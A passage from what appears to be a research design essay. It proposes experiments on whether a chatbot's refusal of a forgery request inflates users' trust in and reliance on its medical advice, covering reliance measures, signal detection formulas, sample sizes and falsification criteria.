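The "Does Not Fit" option can also mislead. Suppose 40 per cent of the neutral group say that moral words don't fit a chatbot, and the rest give it an average of 5. After a refusal, everyone gives a rating. The people who would have opted out give it a 3, and the others give it 5.5. The average is 4.5, so the refusal seems to have lowered moral trust by half a point, though nobody's opinion of the chatbot fell. Researchers should report how many people opted out in each group, and could ask those people for a rating anyway.

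The published evidence for the newer version is also thin. HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, credits it with only 3 of 13 recommended steps in developing a scale, partly because many details are in Ullman's dissertation rather than the paper the reviewers assessed. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the researchers validated the scale online, so it may not work as well when people deal with an actual robot, and that 76.5 per cent of the sample was non-Hispanic White or European American.

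It is also hard to decide when to ask people about a chatbot's integrity. Rating it just before the medicine questions may make people think that integrity is relevant to those questions, but people who rate it afterwards may be judging the chatbot's medical answers. Researchers could therefore randomly assign half of each group to fill in the questionnaire right after the first chat and the other half to go straight to the medicine questions.

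### Why behaviour needs its own measure

Ratings are a poor substitute for observing people's behaviour. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes a game in which people could follow an AI's suggestions. Their behaviour depended on the AI's accuracy, but their stated willingness to accept the AI seemed less sensitive to it. Ibrahim and colleagues found the reverse when they studied chatbot flattery. Warnings lowered trust ratings but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) sensibly cautions against treating an effect on one outcome as a change in trust as a whole, because trust has many meanings.

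*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that used objective measures of *appropriate reliance*, meaning following an AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. The older measure uses only the final decision. It counts people as over-relying if they end up with the AI's wrong answer and under-relying if they reject its right one. But someone who already believed the wrong answer before seeing the AI's would count as over-relying, even though the AI didn't change their answer.

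Twenty of the 22 studies therefore asked people to answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them change their answers. This allows two more precise measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. A perfect user would score 100 per cent on both.

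*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues used *signal detection theory*, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If *R* is the share of right advice that people accept and *W* the share of wrong advice, the two measures are:

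*d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*W*)

*c* = −[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*W*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting it. The averages Berger and colleagues report (34 per cent of right advice and 20 per cent of wrong advice accepted) give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. The participants were not good at recognising bad advice, and mostly avoided it by sticking to their own answers.

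In the invented results for the medicine questions, *d′* is 0.78 and *c* is −0.14 after the neutral exchange. In version A, *d′* is almost unchanged at 0.77 but *c* falls to −0.39, which indicates that people are more willing to accept advice. In version B, *c* stays at −0.14 but *d′* drops to 0.28, which indicates that they are worse at judging which advice to accept.

Each person sees only five wrong replies, so many people will accept all or none of them, which makes *z* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to checking AI's work, recommends a standard correction: adding 0.5 to the number of replies accepted and 1 to the total number of replies. Someone who accepted none of the five would get a rate of 0.5/6, or about 8 per cent.

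In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) go further and ask how much each kind of error reduces performance. They define reliance as the chance that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Suppose the woman and her chatbot disagree on 100 questions, the chatbot is right on 70, and checking the leaflets would show which is right each time. She follows the chatbot on 80 questions, including 60 of the 70 where it is right and 20 of the 30 where it is wrong. She gets 70 answers right, the same as if she had followed the chatbot every time without opening a leaflet, when she could have got all 100. If she had still followed it 80 times but included all 70 questions where it was right, she would have got 90. So 10 of her 30 errors come from relying on the chatbot too often, and the other 20 come from relying on it in the wrong places.

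Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the measure that Guo and colleagues propose all require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. But most people who ask a chatbot about a dose have no answer of their own, and making participants commit to one may cause them to think harder than they would at home. The proposed experiment can do without these initial answers because it randomly assigns who sees the refusal. Each group should contain about as many people who would have given the wrong answer anyway, so any difference between groups comes from what the chatbot did. Researchers could still ask a random quarter of participants to answer first, and use their answers to calculate the three measures.

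### Testing the links between the outcomes

Even if the refusal raises moral trust, stated probability and acceptance of wrong advice, moral trust may not have caused the rise in stated probability, and stated probability may not have caused the rise in acceptance. The refusal could affect each of them separately, and people who are generally trusting will score high on all three.

In a stronger test, researchers would tell some of the people who saw the refusal that a separate filter, made by another company, had blocked the request before it reached the chatbot. If these people trusted the chatbot's medical answers no more than the neutral group did, the effect must have depended on what the refusal seemed to reveal about the chatbot or its makers. If they trusted its answers as much as people who weren't told about the filter, the impression of good character was probably not responsible.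 In Longoni and colleagues' work on government services, people generalized less from one state's algorithm to another's when told that different contractors had trained them.

The effect of belief on behaviour needs its own test, and the display of skill provides only a rough one. A better test would change the belief directly, by truthfully telling some people that the chatbot is right about medicines 75 per cent of the time. If a refusal changes behaviour by making the chatbot seem more accurate, it should have much less effect on people who already know its accuracy.

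### How many people it would take

Suppose that each person judges a single piece of wrong advice, and that the refusal raises acceptance from 40 to 45 per cent. The usual aim is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (called 80 per cent *power*), while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two acceptance rates, the number of people needed in each group is about:

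7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. With proportions of 0.40 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per group. Four groups would need more than 6,000 people in total.

That is far larger than the samples in most research in this area. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect a rise from 40 to about 56 per cent, but would usually miss a rise to 45. Ibrahim and colleagues aimed for 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, but a rise from 40 to 45 per cent is only about 0.10 standard deviations.

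The required sample size also depends on how often the neutral group accepts wrong advice. If that group accepted only 20 per cent of it, detecting a rise to 25 per cent would take about 1,090 people per group. Halving the effect changes the sample size much more, roughly quadrupling it.

Asking each person for several judgements reduces the number of people, but not in proportion. Someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely than others to accept the next, so her second judgement adds less information than a new person's first. If each person judges *m* wrong replies and any two of her judgements have a correlation of *ρ*, researchers can multiply the original number by:

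[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*

The table gives the approximate number of people needed per group.

| Wrong replies per person | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 5 | 430 | 550 | 920 |
| 20 | 220 | 370 | 800 |

If each participant saw five wrong replies and the correlation were 0.2, the experiment would need about 550 people per group, or 2,200 in all. Showing each participant 20 wrong replies would reduce this by another 180 people per group. But the chatbot would then have to answer 80 questions to remain right 75 per cent of the time, and participants would be tired and suspicious long before the end. A pilot study could measure the correlation, which strongly affects the sample size. At 0.5, the experiment would need about 800 people per group even with 20 wrong replies each.

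Collecting more judgements doesn't help if they all concern the same few medicines, because an effect found with five particular wrong replies might not appear with five others. The researchers could write a right and a wrong reply to each of 100 questions, then draw 20 questions for each participant and randomly pick five to get the wrong reply. This would also make right and wrong advice comparable, because some participants would see the right reply to a question and others would see the wrong one.

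### What could go wrong

Participants who see a chatbot refuse something and then answer questions about trust may guess what the researchers are looking for. Presenting the two parts as separate studies would make the link less obvious, and the bonus for correct answers gives people a reason not to just answer as they think the researchers want. Researchers could also test whether such guessing affects the results by telling one small group that they expect a refusal to increase trust and another that they expect it to reduce trust. If the two groups behave alike, guessing probably can't explain the main result.

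People may already have opinions about a product they know, so an unnamed chatbot would suit the main experiment. Vafa and colleagues also left the models in their survey unnamed. But leaving out the name could exaggerate the effect, because people learn something about an unknown chatbot's maker when it refuses a request, while users of a familiar chatbot may have learned that long ago. Repeating the experiment with a well-known brand would show how much of the effect remains.

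A refusal can also show skill, for example if the chatbot explains the law on false documents. The main version should therefore be a plain refusal with an ordinary reason, such as that the document would deceive the landlord. Before the experiment, other people could rate how much knowledge each of the four replies seems to require, and the researchers could rewrite any refusal that scored higher than the neutral note. Adding a group that sees a well-informed refusal would test whether good conduct raises judgements of ability mainly when it looks difficult. The researchers should also control how much skill the misconduct reply shows, because a convincing forgery would show that the chatbot is good at paperwork.

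Being refused is also annoying, but participants may react differently from real users because the researchers would have told them to make the request. Someone who needs the payslip may resent the refusal, while someone playing a part may admire it. Half the participants could instead read another user's conversation, which would show whether being refused personally affects the results. If annoyed participants leave early, those who remain will be the ones who minded least, so the researchers should compare dropout rates between groups.

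### Hours, days and real users

An effect that disappears within ten minutes would matter much less than one that lasts a month. To find out how long the effect lasts, researchers could randomly assign people to answer the medicine questions immediately, after half an hour of other tasks, the next day or a week later. Each delay needs its own neutral group, since people's trust in any chatbot may change over time.

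A study is unlikely to detect the effect separately at every delay. Suppose acceptance rises by 5 percentage points and this effect halves every day. After three days it would be about 0.6 points, and a study of that day alone would need roughly 100,000 people per group. Fitting one curve to the data from all the delays would require far fewer people and would estimate how quickly the effect shrinks.

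The effect may fade because people forget, or because they learn from experience, as they did with the cat-feeding robot, whose good demonstration mattered less and less as the imagined weeks went by. The researchers could randomly choose who is told the correct answer after each question, then compare how the effect fades in the two groups. The woman with the painkiller would be in the group that is never told.

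A chatbot company could study real users by varying the sample conversations that new users often see. It could randomly assign each new user to see either a refusal or a neutral exchange of the same length among the samples. The company could not ethically test users' trust by giving them wrong doses, but it could record, with their consent, how often they open the sources beneath medical answers over the following weeks. This would miss anyone who checks an answer elsewhere, such as in the leaflet that comes with a medicine, so the company would also need to ask some users whether they checked answers in other ways.

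To measure how often people accept wrong advice, pharmacists would have to find errors that the chatbot made on its own. If 5 per cent of its medical answers were wrong, the company would need about 30,600 answers per group to collect 1,530 errors. The large chatbots have enough users to provide that many answers, even with only one answer per user.

People who ask a chatbot for forged documents probably differ from other users in how much risk they take with medicines, so comparing users who have seen a refusal with users who haven't would not isolate the effect of the refusal. A company could instead randomly vary whether the chatbot's refusals are bare, friendly or well explained, using only requests it would refuse anyway. That would show which kind of refusal affects later trust most, but not how any of them compares with no refusal.

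### Which result would count against the idea

The hypothesis is that a refusal raises people's belief in unrelated answers more than it should, and that people accept more wrong advice as a result. Several outcomes would contradict part of this hypothesis. The table compares the refusal with the neutral exchange.

| Moral trust | Stated probability | Wrong advice accepted | What it would suggest |
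|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The whole path may hold |
| Higher | Same | Same | People think the chatbot is good but no more accurate |
| Higher | Higher | Same | People believe it more but act no differently |
| Same | Same | Higher | People rely on it more for some other reason |
| Lower | Lower | Lower | Refusals put people off |

A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that two groups are the same, so the researchers would have to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. Ibrahim and colleagues did this for their warning labels, counting a result as support for no meaningful effect only if every improvement compatible with the data was below 0.15 standard deviations.

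A similar rule here might set the limits at 3 points of overgeneralized trust and a 5-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice. With 550 people per group, five wrong replies per person and a correlation of 0.2 between the same person's judgements, the margin of error on the rise in acceptance would be about 3.5 points either way. An observed rise of zero would therefore rule out a 5-point effect, but a rise of 2 points would not, because the true rise could be as high as 5.5 points.

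The hypothesis would fail, at least for refusals and medical advice, if both results were clearly below their limits and the display of skill raised stated probability and acceptance in the same experiment. If the display of skill also had no effect, the researchers would have to improve the experiment before concluding anything about refusals.
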